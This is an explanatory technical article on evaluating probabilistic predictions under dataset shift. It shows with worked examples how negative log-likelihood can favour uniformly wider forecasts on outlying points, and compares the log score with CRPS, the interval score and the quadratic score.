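# Log-likelihood on out-of-distribution test points: why it can reward wider predictions, and how to evaluate uncertainty under dataset shift

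## Predictive distributions, log-likelihood and dataset shift

Out-of-distribution log-likelihood measures how well a model's probabilistic predictions fit data unlike its training data. For each test case, the model outputs a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. An evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model assigned to the actual outcome, then averages over the cases. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use this average to compare methods of estimating uncertainty, reasoning that a good model should be less certain where it has little relevant training data. However, a model that is uncertain everywhere can also score well.

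### From a prediction to a score

Suppose a courier firm trains a regression model to predict delivery time from distance and time of day. An ordinary regression model returns a single number for each delivery, while a probabilistic one returns a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, which define a normal (Gaussian) distribution over delivery times. Widening a prediction means raising $s$, which spreads the probability over a longer range of times.

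Suppose the model predicts $m = 20$ minutes and $s = 2$ minutes for a delivery, which then takes $y = 23$ minutes. A normal distribution puts 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% prediction interval is $20 \pm 3.92$, or 16.08 to 23.92 minutes, which contains the outcome. The residual $r = y - m$ is 3 minutes, and the standardised residual $z = r/s$ is 1.5.

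The log-likelihood needs the density at the outcome. For a normal distribution, with natural logarithms and the sign flipped so that lower is better,

$$-\ln p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \ln s + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Here that comes to $0.919 + 0.693 + 1.125 = 2.737$. The average of this quantity over a test set is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called the log score. The middle term rises with $s$ and the last term falls, so widening the prediction can raise or lower the total, depending on the residual.

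A density can exceed 1, so an NLL can be negative. Its value also depends on the units. If the firm recorded seconds instead of minutes, every model's NLL would rise by $\ln 60$, about 4.09. Only differences in NLL between models on the same outcomes indicate which model is better. For a classifier, the probability of the observed label replaces the density.

### What a proper score guarantees

A scoring rule is a function that maps a forecast distribution and an outcome to a number. The standard account of which rules to trust is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a technical report that later writers usually cite in its 2007 journal version. If lower scores are better, a rule is *proper* when no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution of the outcome, and *strictly proper* when every other forecast has a higher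 expected score. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, so their inequalities are reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work uses the lower-is-better convention.

Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the predicted mean $m$ and gives the same score to every predicted standard deviation $s$. Adding the predicted variance to penalize vague predictions gives $(y-m)^2 + s^2$, which is not proper. Lindgren (2026) shows in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that the expected value of this score is lowest at $s = 0$ whatever the true spread, so the best strategy is to claim certainty.

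The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let $q$ be the true density of the outcome and $p$ the forecast. The expected NLL of the forecast, minus the expected NLL of the truth, is

$$\int q(y)\,\bigl[-\ln p(y) + \ln q(y)\bigr]\,dy = \int q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It remains to show that it is never negative. For any positive $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Put $t = p(y)/q(y)$ and integrate over the outcomes where $q$ is positive:

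$$\int q\,\ln\frac{p}{q}\,dy \;\le\; \int q\left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right)dy = \int p\,dy - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ agree, except perhaps on a set of outcomes with probability zero. The argument requires the true distribution's expected loss to be finite.

The guarantee also holds for a regression model, which issues a different forecast for each input. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the expected score is lowest when the forecast at each input equals the true distribution of outcomes at that input. This is true even if the test inputs do not resemble the training inputs. If a model somehow had the right distribution for every delivery in an unfamiliar city, it would have the best log score there on average.

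A proper score therefore remains proper under dataset shift, but the shift makes it very unlikely that any model in the comparison is right. Propriety ensures that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it does not determine which of two wrong forecasts should rank higher.

Strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare two normal forecasts of a normal outcome. Both have the correct mean, but one has double the true variance and the other has half. The log score ranks the forecast with doubled variance higher, since its excess expected loss is about 0.097, against 0.153 for the one with halved variance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a strictly proper rule that compares cumulative distributions,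 reverses this ranking. The two scores also gave different rankings for real forecasts in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of competing epidemic forecasts. Among ten leading entrants, Buchweitz and colleagues found one that ranked sixth under the log score and second under the CRPS.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations, and they conclude that the application has to determine the choice of score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) similarly concludes that imperfect systems cannot be ranked definitively without some further measure of quality. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) observes that strict propriety gives no general guarantee even for forecasts near the best one, and that in practice nobody has the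 true distribution to check against.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A single score combines calibration and sharpness, which are worth looking at separately. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. For prediction intervals, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside, which should be close to 95% for a calibrated model's 95% intervals. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions or intervals are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome is known.

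Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, say that forecasting should aim to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster, who knows $\mu$, predicts that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes.

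Both forecasters pass the usual calibration check, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, and both have 95% intervals that cover 95% of outcomes. But the ideal forecaster's intervals are 3.92 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 5.54. The expected NLL is 1.419 for the ideal forecaster and 1.766 for the climatological one, so the log score penalizes needlessly wide forecasts in this example, where the conditions of the forecast never change. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes NLL in this sense as rewarding calibration and sharpness jointly.

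Coverage is an average, so it can hide overconfidence on some kinds of input. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish marginal coverage, taken over all inputs together, from conditional coverage, which has to hold for each kind of input. Suppose 90% of deliveries are of a familiar kind, and a model's 95% intervals cover 98% of those but only 68% of the unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is then exactly 95%, even though the model is overconfident on the unfamiliar deliveries, where it should be careful.

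### Outliers and shifts

The word "outlier" can mean at least three things, and mixing them up can distort an evaluation under shift. An *input outlier* is a case whose inputs lie far from the training data, such as a 40 km delivery for a model trained on trips of up to 10 km. An *outcome outlier* is a case whose outcome lies far from the prediction, such as an ordinary 5 km trip that was predicted to take 20 minutes but took 50 because the van broke down. A *corrupted label* is an error in the recorded outcome, such as 200 minutes entered for a trip that took 20.

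A trip can be an outlier in its input but not in its outcome, or the reverse. If delivery time keeps rising with distance at the same rate, the model may predict the 40 km trip very well, so its outcome is not an outlier. The trip on which the van broke down had a typical input but an outlying outcome. The formula for the NLL contains the predicted mean, the predicted spread and the recorded outcome, but not the input. A residual of 30 minutes at a given predicted spread therefore gives the same NLL whether it came from an unfamiliar route, a breakdown or a typing error.

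Corrupted labels are the most awkward case, because giving them more probability would not make a model of deliveries better. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) distinguishes the true outcome from the recorded one for this reason, and warns that errors in the record can lead an evaluator to select the wrong forecast.

Dataset shift concerns the whole test set, whereas an outlier is a single case. A test set is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and shifted if it comes from a different one. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcomes stays the same, while in *conditional shift* that relationship changes.

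Lindgren's notes contain a small covariate-shift experiment, though not under that name. He simulated 20 training points with inputs between 0 and 1, and 2,000 test points with inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, so that about half the test inputs lie outside the training range. The rule generating the outcomes was the same throughout. Their mean falls steadily with the input and their standard deviation grows, from 0.14 at the lowest test input to 7.4 at the highest. Three fitted models compete with the true one. Lindgren reports a rescaled version of the normal log score, which converts to these NLLs:

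| Model | Training points | Test points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, constant spread | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| Linear mean, constant spread | 1.51 | 3.33 |
| Linear mean, spread varies with input | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| True model | 1.42 | 1.46 |

The three fitted models are hard to tell apart on the training points. On the test points, the two with a constant spread do much worse, and Lindgren found that a few observations contributed most of the penalty for the cruder one. The third model stays close to the truth because it predicts wide distributions where outcomes scatter and narrow ones elsewhere.

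Even the true model's score rises between the two columns, from 1.42 to 1.46. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores from different sets of cases depend on both the quality of the forecasts and how predictable the cases were. A rise in one model's NLL from an in-distribution set to a shifted one is therefore weak evidence about that model, and it is safer to compare models on the same cases.

As an example of conditional shift, suppose the city lowers its speed limits. The firm makes the same trips at the same times of day, but they all take longer. The inputs look the same as before, so a model can't detect the shift from them alone. Conformal prediction, a popular method for building intervals with guaranteed coverage, doesn't protect against this. Its guarantee relies on the test cases being statistically interchangeable with the cases used to set the interval widths, and Gillis and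 Trappenberg list dataset shift as one way this assumption can fail.

### Two models and one shifted test set

Suppose the courier firm has two models that predict the same mean for every delivery, but model A always predicts a standard deviation of 2 minutes and model B always predicts 6. In the district where the firm collected its training data, the residuals have a root mean square of 2 minutes, so A's standard deviation is correct and B's is three times too large. A also has the lower NLL, at 2.11 compared with 2.77 for B.

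The firm then expands into a new district, where the predicted means are poor and the residuals have a root mean square of 8 minutes. Both models are now overconfident. Model A's NLL is 9.61 and model B's is 3.60. B's lead of 6 points may not be evidence that it handles unfamiliar deliveries well, because it predicts a spread of 6 minutes everywhere, whether or not the district is new. A researcher who reports only the shifted test set would miss this and conclude that B is much more robust than A.

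## Why widening a prediction improves its score on an outlying point

Model B's lead in the courier firm's new district follows from the Gaussian NLL, which adds a cost of width to a cost of a miss:

$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{r^2}{2s^2}.$$

Doubling $s$ adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the first term, whatever the initial value of $s$, and divides the second term by four. This reduces the second term only slightly when the outcome is close to the prediction, because the term is already small, but the reduction is much larger than 0.69 when the outcome is many standard deviations away.

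### When widening pays on a single point

The slope of the NLL with respect to $\ln s$ is $1 - r^2/s^2$, which is negative exactly when $|r| > s$. A slight widening therefore lowers the NLL if the outcome lies more than one predicted standard deviation from the mean, and raises it otherwise. Even when a normal forecast is exactly right, about 32% of outcomes lie that far out, so a slight widening would improve the score on those points but worsen the average over all points.

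A larger widening needs a larger residual to justify it. Multiplying $s$ by $k$ changes the NLL by

$$\ln k - \frac{z^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is the standardised residual before the change. Doubling $s$ pays when $|z|$ is above 1.36, and multiplying it by ten pays when $|z|$ is above 2.16.

The table compares an ordinary residual of 1 with an outlying residual of 5.

| Predicted $s$ | NLL at $r = 1$ | NLL at $r = 5$ |
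|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 13.42 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 3.35 |

On the outlying point, the NLL falls from 13.42 at $s = 1$ to its minimum of 3.03 at $s = 5$, then rises slowly. Widening from $s = 1$ to $s = 5$ lowers the NLL by 10.39 on that point and raises it by 1.13 on the ordinary point, so the improvement on one outlying point can offset the losses on about nine ordinary ones. An evaluator who selects test points because their outcomes were surprising has selected points on which widening lowers the NLL.

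### The best width on average

A model has to state $s$ before the outcome is known, so what matters is the expected NLL. Suppose that the outcomes have noise variance $v$ and that the predicted mean is off by a bias $b$. The expected squared residual is then $v + b^2$, and the expected NLL is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{v + b^2}{2s^2}.$$

*Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) gives the same expression with the sign reversed. Its slope with respect to $s^2$ is

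$$\frac{s^2 - (v + b^2)}{2s^4},$$

which is negative when $s^2$ is below $v + b^2$ and positive when it is above. The single best choice is therefore $s^2 = v + b^2$, the mean squared error of the predicted mean. *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) contains essentially this proof for asset returns with a mean of zero, where there is no bias and the best $s^2$ is just the noise variance.

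A model can estimate the noise exactly and still make predictions that are too narrow, because their spread must also allow for errors in the predicted mean. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, split the best variance into three parts. The aleatoric part is the noise in the outcomes. The epistemic part is the uncertainty about the true mean that remains given the training data. The bias part is the squared gap between the best estimate of the mean from those data and the mean the model predicts. The epistemic and bias parts can grow on unfamiliar inputs even if the noise stays the same.

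This happened to model A. If delivery times in the new district are as noisy as in the old one, $v$ is still 4 and A's standard deviation of 2 minutes describes the noise correctly. But the residuals there have a root mean square of 8 minutes, so the mean squared error is 64, and 60 of that comes from errors in the predicted means. The best constant $s$ is therefore 8 minutes, which gives an NLL of 3.50. Model B's standard deviation of 6 minutes gives 3.60, and a standard deviation of 10 minutes everywhere would give 3.54, which is better than B. A model that was too wide would match A's NLL of 9.61 only at a standard deviation of about 5,960 minutes, or four days.

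A wider prediction also makes the score less sensitive to errors in the mean, because a bias of $b$ adds $b^2/(2s^2)$ to the expected NLL. A bias of 3 minutes adds 1.125 for model A and only 0.125 for model B. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* to measure epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. Their measure based on the log score divides the squared disagreement between the members' means by the members' predicted variances. It fell when they raised all the predicted variances, even though they left the means unchanged.

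### Widening can pay without a shift

The formula includes only the mean squared error, so it doesn't matter whether the error comes from a shift or from a model that was already wrong. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, using test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They simulated outcomes whose noise variance is always above 1, then fitted a Bayesian regression that fixed that variance at 1. A Bayesian regression has a probability distribution over its coefficients, called the posterior, and a wider posterior gives wider predictions. As they widened an approximate posterior in steps, the test log-likelihood kept improving even though the approximation moved further from the exact posterior.

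The choice of posterior changed the scientific conclusion. Under the exact posterior, the slope's 95% credible interval (a range with 95% of the posterior probability) is 0.63 to 1.07, so the input and the outcome are clearly related. The approximation with the best test log-likelihood gives an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero and so does not show a clear relationship.

In a second simulation, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, so the model's mean was wrong. They approximated the posterior with SWAG, an off-the-shelf method, and tried five learning rates. The rate with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation of the posterior. Its interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, compared with −1.96 to −1.79 under the exact posterior. Tuning a setting by held-out log-likelihood can therefore widen a model unintentionally.

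These wider predictions were better forecasts of new data, since the original ones were too narrow. They were worse only as descriptions of what can be inferred about the slope from the data. Still, the example shows that widening predictions can raise log-likelihood without the model having learned anything more about the relationship.

The log score does penalize width, and Deshpande and colleagues also constructed a case where the wider model scores worse. They fitted two models to a noisy sine wave. One recovered the wave well, with a root mean squared error of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. The other missed the wave almost entirely, with an error of 0.737, but had the better test log-likelihood because its spread suited the size of its errors.

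### Errors of width are not symmetric

Let $s$ be $k$ times its best value. The expected NLL then exceeds its minimum by

$$\ln k + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k^2} - 1\right).$$

Doubling the best $s$ raises the expected NLL by 0.32, while halving it raises it by 0.81. The increase is 1.81 when $s$ is ten times too wide and 47.2 when it is ten times too narrow. If $k$ is the ratio of $s$ to its best value, the increase grows like $\ln k$ as $s$ gets wider and like $1/k^2$ as it gets narrower. These figures hold even if the errors aren't normal, because the expected NLL of a normal forecast depends on the errors only through their mean square.

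Buchweitz and colleagues prove that this asymmetry, seen in their comparison of two normal forecasts, also holds when the forecast and the truth differ only in scale and are both Laplace, both exponential or both from one of several other families. But for the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, the two errors are penalized equally, and for the inverse gamma distribution the asymmetry is reversed.

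They also checked it on 30 climate models' simulations of summer temperature maxima. At each location, they first shifted the simulated distribution to match the observed mean, so that only the spread could be wrong. Where a model's spread was too narrow, they replaced it with one that was too wide by the same factor. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence improved for all 30 models.

A forecaster who expects a shift but can't predict its direction should therefore predict a wider spread than the training data has. Buchweitz and colleagues prove this for a forecaster who knows the training distribution perfectly but faces a test distribution with a different spread. Suppose the predicted mean is correct, the training standard deviation is 1, and the test standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 or ½. The average test variance is $(4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125$, so the predicted standard deviation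 $s$ that minimizes the expected NLL is $\sqrt{2.125} \approx 1.46$. Using it instead of 1 lowers the expected NLL by 0.19.

### The best width need not give the stated coverage

If the errors are normal with mean zero, the $s$ with the best NLL also gives 95% intervals that contain 95% of outcomes. Under shift, the share of outcomes these intervals contain can be far from 95%.

If $v = 1$ and $b^2 = 15$, the mean squared error is 16 and the NLL is lowest at $s = 4$. If every predicted mean is too low by $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, the outcomes cluster tightly around a point that far above the prediction. The 95% interval with $s = 4$ extends 7.84 on each side of the prediction and contains more than 99.99% of the outcomes. To contain 95% of them, the upper end only has to reach $3.87 + 1.64 = 5.52$ above the prediction, which needs $s = 2.8$. That narrower value would worsen the NLL by 0.16.

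Now suppose the errors are normal with mean zero and variance 16. The mean squared error is the same, and so is the normal forecast's NLL at every value of $s$, but $s = 4$ now gives exactly 95% coverage and $s = 2.8$ gives only 83%. Coverage therefore needs to be checked separately from the NLL.

Coverage depends on the whole distribution of errors. An appendix to *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) shows that the expected Gaussian NLL depends on the true distribution only through its mean and covariance, the multivariate version of variance. Even if a model fits both perfectly, the score isn't affected by the rest of the distribution's shape, including where its middle 95% lies.

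### A few outlying points among many ordinary ones

Most test sets are mixtures. Suppose 95% of the points have a mean squared residual of 1 and the other 5% have one of 25. A model that predicts $s = 1$ everywhere has the right width for the first group but is five times too narrow for the second.

The mean squared residual over the whole set is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 25 = 2.2$, so the best single $s$ is $\sqrt{2.2}$, or 1.48. The average NLLs are:

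| Points | Share | NLL at $s = 1$ | NLL at $s = 1.48$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1.42 | 1.54 | +0.12 |
| Outlying | 5% | 13.42 | 6.99 | −6.42 |
| All | 100% | 2.02 | 1.81 | −0.21 |

The overall score improves by 0.21, even though the average score on ordinary points worsens by 0.12. If the residuals in both groups are normal with mean zero, about 74% of test points score worse after the widening. A researcher who counted how many points each model scored better on would therefore prefer the narrow model, despite its worse average score.

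If $s$ already suits the ordinary points, some widening improves the average score when any share of the points, however small, has a larger mean squared residual. In this example, even doubling $s$ improves the average score once more than about 3.5% of the points are outlying.

Overall coverage also hides the difference between the groups. With normal residuals, 95% intervals at $s = 1.48$ contain 96.8% of all outcomes but only 44% of the outlying ones.

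A model that could tell the groups apart would do much better. Predicting $s = 1$ for the ordinary points and $s = 5$ for the outlying ones gives an average NLL of 1.50, which is 0.52 lower than the original. Uniform widening achieves about 40% of that improvement without telling the groups apart.

### Heavier tails can replace a wider centre

A forecast can also protect itself against outlying points through its shape. The Student-t distribution resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, meaning that it puts more probability far from the centre. A parameter $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy they are. In one dimension its NLL, which *SNAP-UQ* (2025) writes in an equivalent form, is

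$$c_\nu + \ln s + \frac{\nu + 1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{\nu s^2}\right),$$

where $c_\nu$ depends only on $\nu$. Here $s$ is a scale parameter and is somewhat smaller than the standard deviation. As $\nu$ grows, the distribution approaches the normal one and the last term approaches $r^2/(2s^2)$. For a fixed $\nu$, the cost of a very large miss grows only with the logarithm of the residual.

To compare shapes fairly, we use a Student-t distribution with $\nu = 5$ and $s = 0.93$, whose middle half is about as wide as that of a normal distribution with $s = 1$.

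| Residual | Normal NLL | Student-t NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 6.65 |
| 50 | 1,250.92 | 19.99 |

The heavier tails raise the negative log-likelihood by 0.10 at a residual of 1 and lower it by 6.77 at a residual of 5. If every ordinary residual in the mixed test set has size 1 and every outlying one has size 5, the Student-t forecast averages 1.78 without widening the centre, which is better than the best normal forecast's 1.81. If the residuals within each group vary in size but keep the same mean squares, the Student-t average is lower still, because the logarithm in its score flattens out as residuals grow.

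Widening a Student-t forecast improves its score on the same points as widening a normal forecast, those with $|r| > s$, but the improvement is smaller. At a residual of $5s$, a 1% increase in $s$ lowers the normal NLL by 0.24 and the Student-t NLL by 0.04 when $\nu = 5$.

The shape also matters when a model is trained to lower the NLL, because the slope of the penalty determines how strongly a residual shifts the predicted mean. *Robust inversion via semistochastic dimensionality reduction* (2011) calls this slope the influence function. For a normal forecast, it keeps growing with the residual. For a Student-t forecast, it peaks at a residual of $\sqrt{\nu}$ scale units, about 2.2 when $\nu = 5$, and then declines. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) divides the slope by the residual to get a weight. This weight is constant for a normal forecast, but for a Student-t forecast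 with $\nu = 5$ it falls from 1 at a residual of one scale unit to 0.2 at five.

There is some evidence that heavy tails are useful in practice. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, trained Bayesian neural networks with several assumed outcome distributions and found that a Student-t with five degrees of freedom generally did best, even when it didn't match the noise in the data. This supports heavy tails as a default for training, but it doesn't show that such models perform better under shift, because the predictions were judged by squared error and CRPS on test points split at random from the same data as the training points.

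A model whose predictive distribution has a better shape can get a better NLL even if its mean is worse. Deshpande and colleagues simulated outcomes with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, and fitted two models to 100,000 of them. One had the right form for the mean but assumed normal noise, while the other assumed Laplace noise but had its intercept fixed at the wrong value. On 395,000 test points, the Laplace model had the better NLL (1.389 against 1.420) but the worse root mean squared error (1.025 against 1.000). So when two models' distributions have different shapes, you can't tell from NLL alone which model has the better mean or the better-chosen spread.

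### The same effect in classification

A classifier has no standard deviation to widen, but it can become vaguer by moving probability from its favoured class to the others. With two classes, a stated confidence $c$ in the favoured class and an accuracy $a$, its NLL, usually called cross-entropy, is

$$-a\ln c - (1 - a)\ln(1 - c).$$

This is lowest when the confidence $c$ equals the accuracy $a$. On a single point, lowering the confidence helps if the prediction was wrong and hurts if it was right. On average, a small reduction helps whenever the confidence exceeds the accuracy.

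Suppose two binary classifiers always predict the same class as each other, but one always assigns its prediction a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.60. On familiar data, where both are right 95% of the time, the first has an NLL of 0.20 and the second 0.53. If a shift cuts their accuracy to 60%, the first has an NLL of 1.23 and the second 0.67. The second classifier now looks much more robust, even though it predicts the same classes and its confidence is no lower on shifted inputs than on familiar ones.

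In classification, unlike in regression, there is a limit to how much vagueness can raise the NLL. A classifier that gives each of $K$ classes the same probability has an NLL of $\ln K$, whatever the shift. With two classes this is 0.69, only 0.02 worse than the best constant confidence at 60% accuracy. With ten classes it is 2.30, which is easier to beat. If the confident classifier spreads its remaining 0.05 evenly over the other nine classes, it scores 2.11 at 60% accuracy. The uniform forecast does better only when accuracy falls below about 56%.

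## Choosing a scoring rule by what it charges for width

The log score adds the same penalty of 0.69 each time the predicted spread doubles, however wide the forecast already is. Other proper scores penalize width at different rates, and some limit how much a forecaster can gain by widening.

### Four alternatives to the log score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome $y$:

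$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

At each threshold $x$, the forecast gives a probability that the outcome is at most $x$. The integrand is the squared error of that probability, so, as Lindgren remarks, the CRPS adds up a simple yes-or-no score over every threshold. It also equals $E|X - y| - \tfrac12 E|X - X'|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. An evaluator can therefore estimate it from samples, without a density. For a normal forecast,

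$$\text{CRPS} = s\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. The result has the units of the outcome. For the delivery with $m = 20$, $s = 2$ and $y = 23$, it is 1.99 minutes.

The interval score applies to a prediction interval from $l$ to $u$. Gneiting and Raftery recommend it because it takes account of width as well as coverage. For a 95% interval,

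$$\text{IS} = (u - l) + 40\,\max(l - y,\,0) + 40\,\max(y - u,\,0).$$

The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the fraction of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. The 95% interval for the delivery contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 7.84 minutes.

The Dawid-Sebastiani score needs only a mean and a variance:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{(y - m)^2}{s^2} + \ln s^2.$$

For normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score equals $2\,\mathrm{NLL} - \ln 2\pi$, so it ranks them the same way the NLL does. For other shapes, it uses only the forecast's mean and variance, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

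The quadratic score uses the forecast density $p$ directly:

$$\text{QS} = -2p(y) + \int p(x)^2\,dx = -\frac{2\varphi(z)}{s} + \frac{1}{2s\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where the second form is for a normal forecast. The integral penalizes concentrated forecasts, and Buchweitz and colleagues note that the score would be improper without it. Unlike the other scores here, it has a ceiling for any given $s$. As the residual grows, $p(y)$ approaches zero and the score levels off at $1/(2s\sqrt{\pi})$.

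### Where widening starts to pay, and how much it pays

The slope of the normal CRPS with respect to $s$ is unusually simple:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CRPS}}{\partial s} = 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

Slightly widening a prediction lowers the CRPS when the residual exceeds $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$ predicted standard deviations, whereas it improves the log score only when the residual exceeds one predicted standard deviation. Widening improves the interval score only if the outcome falls outside the interval. Log-likelihood is therefore not the only score that can favor wider predictions on outlying points.

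The size of the advantage differs between the scoring rules. Since $\varphi(z)$ can't be negative, the CRPS never falls by more than $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, for each unit added to $s$. The slope of the NLL, $1/s - r^2/s^3$, has no lower bound. The interval score is in between. Adding a unit to $s$ raises it by 3.92 if the outcome is inside the interval and lowers it by 74.5 if the outcome is still outside after the widening.

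The table shows what happens when a forecaster widens a normal forecast from $s = 1$ to $s = 5$.

| Score | Slight widening pays once the residual exceeds | Change at $r = 1$ | Change at $r = 5$ | Change at $r = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | $s$ | +1.13 | −10.39 | −1,198.39 |
| 95% interval score | $1.96s$ | +15.68 | −105.92 | −297.91 |
| CRPS | $0.83s$ | +0.65 | −1.42 | −2.26 |
| Quadratic score | $0.73s$ | +0.10 | −0.32 | −0.23 |

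The rows have different units, so values are comparable only within a row. At a single point with a residual of 5, the gain from widening offsets the loss on about nine ordinary points under the NLL, seven under the interval score, three under the quadratic score and two under the CRPS. At a residual of 50, the NLL figure rises to over 1,000, while the CRPS figure is only 3.5.

The same differences appear with the courier firm's two models. Assume the residuals are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 minutes in the old district and 8 minutes in the new one.

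| Score | A, old | B, old | A, new | B, new | B wins overall if the new district's share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 2.11 | 2.77 | 9.61 | 3.60 | 10% |
| 95% interval score | 9.4 | 23.5 | 136.4 | 43.6 | 13% |
| CRPS | 1.13 | 1.66 | 5.45 | 4.59 | 38% |
| Quadratic score | −0.141 | −0.079 | 0.044 | −0.033 | 45% |

Model B wins in the new district under every score, so switching from NLL to CRPS doesn't make a uniformly wide model look bad on a shifted test set. The switch shrinks B's lead to 0.86 minutes, or 16% of A's score. On a test set that mixes the districts, it also raises the proportion of shifted cases B needs to come out ahead.

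The rules differ even more in how they penalize very wide forecasts. In the new district, a very wide forecast becomes as bad as A at a standard deviation of 5,960 minutes under the NLL, 35 minutes under the interval score and 17 minutes under the CRPS. This never happens under the quadratic score, because an almost infinitely wide forecast scores close to zero, which is better than A's 0.044. Capping the penalty for a miss limits how much one outlier can affect the score, but it doesn't ensure that the rule penalizes width enough.

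### Too wide or too narrow by the same factor

Now suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution and the forecast has the right mean. The table shows how much the forecast's expected loss exceeds that of the true distribution when its spread is double or half the right value.

| Score | Spread doubled | Spread halved |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | 0.64 | 1.61 |
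| 95% interval score | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Quadratic score | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |

The CRPS is the only one of these that penalizes the doubled spread more. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that this holds for any scale family, not just the normal distribution. A scale family is a set of distributions that share a shape and differ only by stretching.

The proof uses two properties of the excess loss. For the CRPS, the excess loss of a forecast $F$ when the truth is $G$ is

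$$d(F, G) = \int \bigl(F(x) - G(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

Swapping $F$ and $G$ leaves this unchanged. Stretching both distributions by a factor $k$ multiplies it by $k$, just as converting the data from minutes to seconds multiplies every CRPS by 60.

A forecast with a spread of 2 when the true spread is 1 has the same excess loss as a forecast with a spread of 1 when the true spread is 2, because swapping the forecast and true distributions leaves the excess loss unchanged. Shrinking both distributions by half then halves the excess loss and gives a forecast with a spread of ½ when the true spread is 1. A forecast twice as wide as the truth therefore has double the excess loss of one half as wide. In general, overestimating the spread by a factor $k$ produces $k$ times the excess loss of underestimating it by the same factor.

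The quadratic score's excess loss is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. It too stays the same when the densities are swapped, but stretching both distributions by $k$ divides it by $k$. The same argument then gives the opposite result, and the forecast that is too narrow has $k$ times the excess loss of the one that is too wide. The Dawid-Sebastiani score's excess loss is not symmetric, but direct calculation shows that it is also larger for the narrow forecast.

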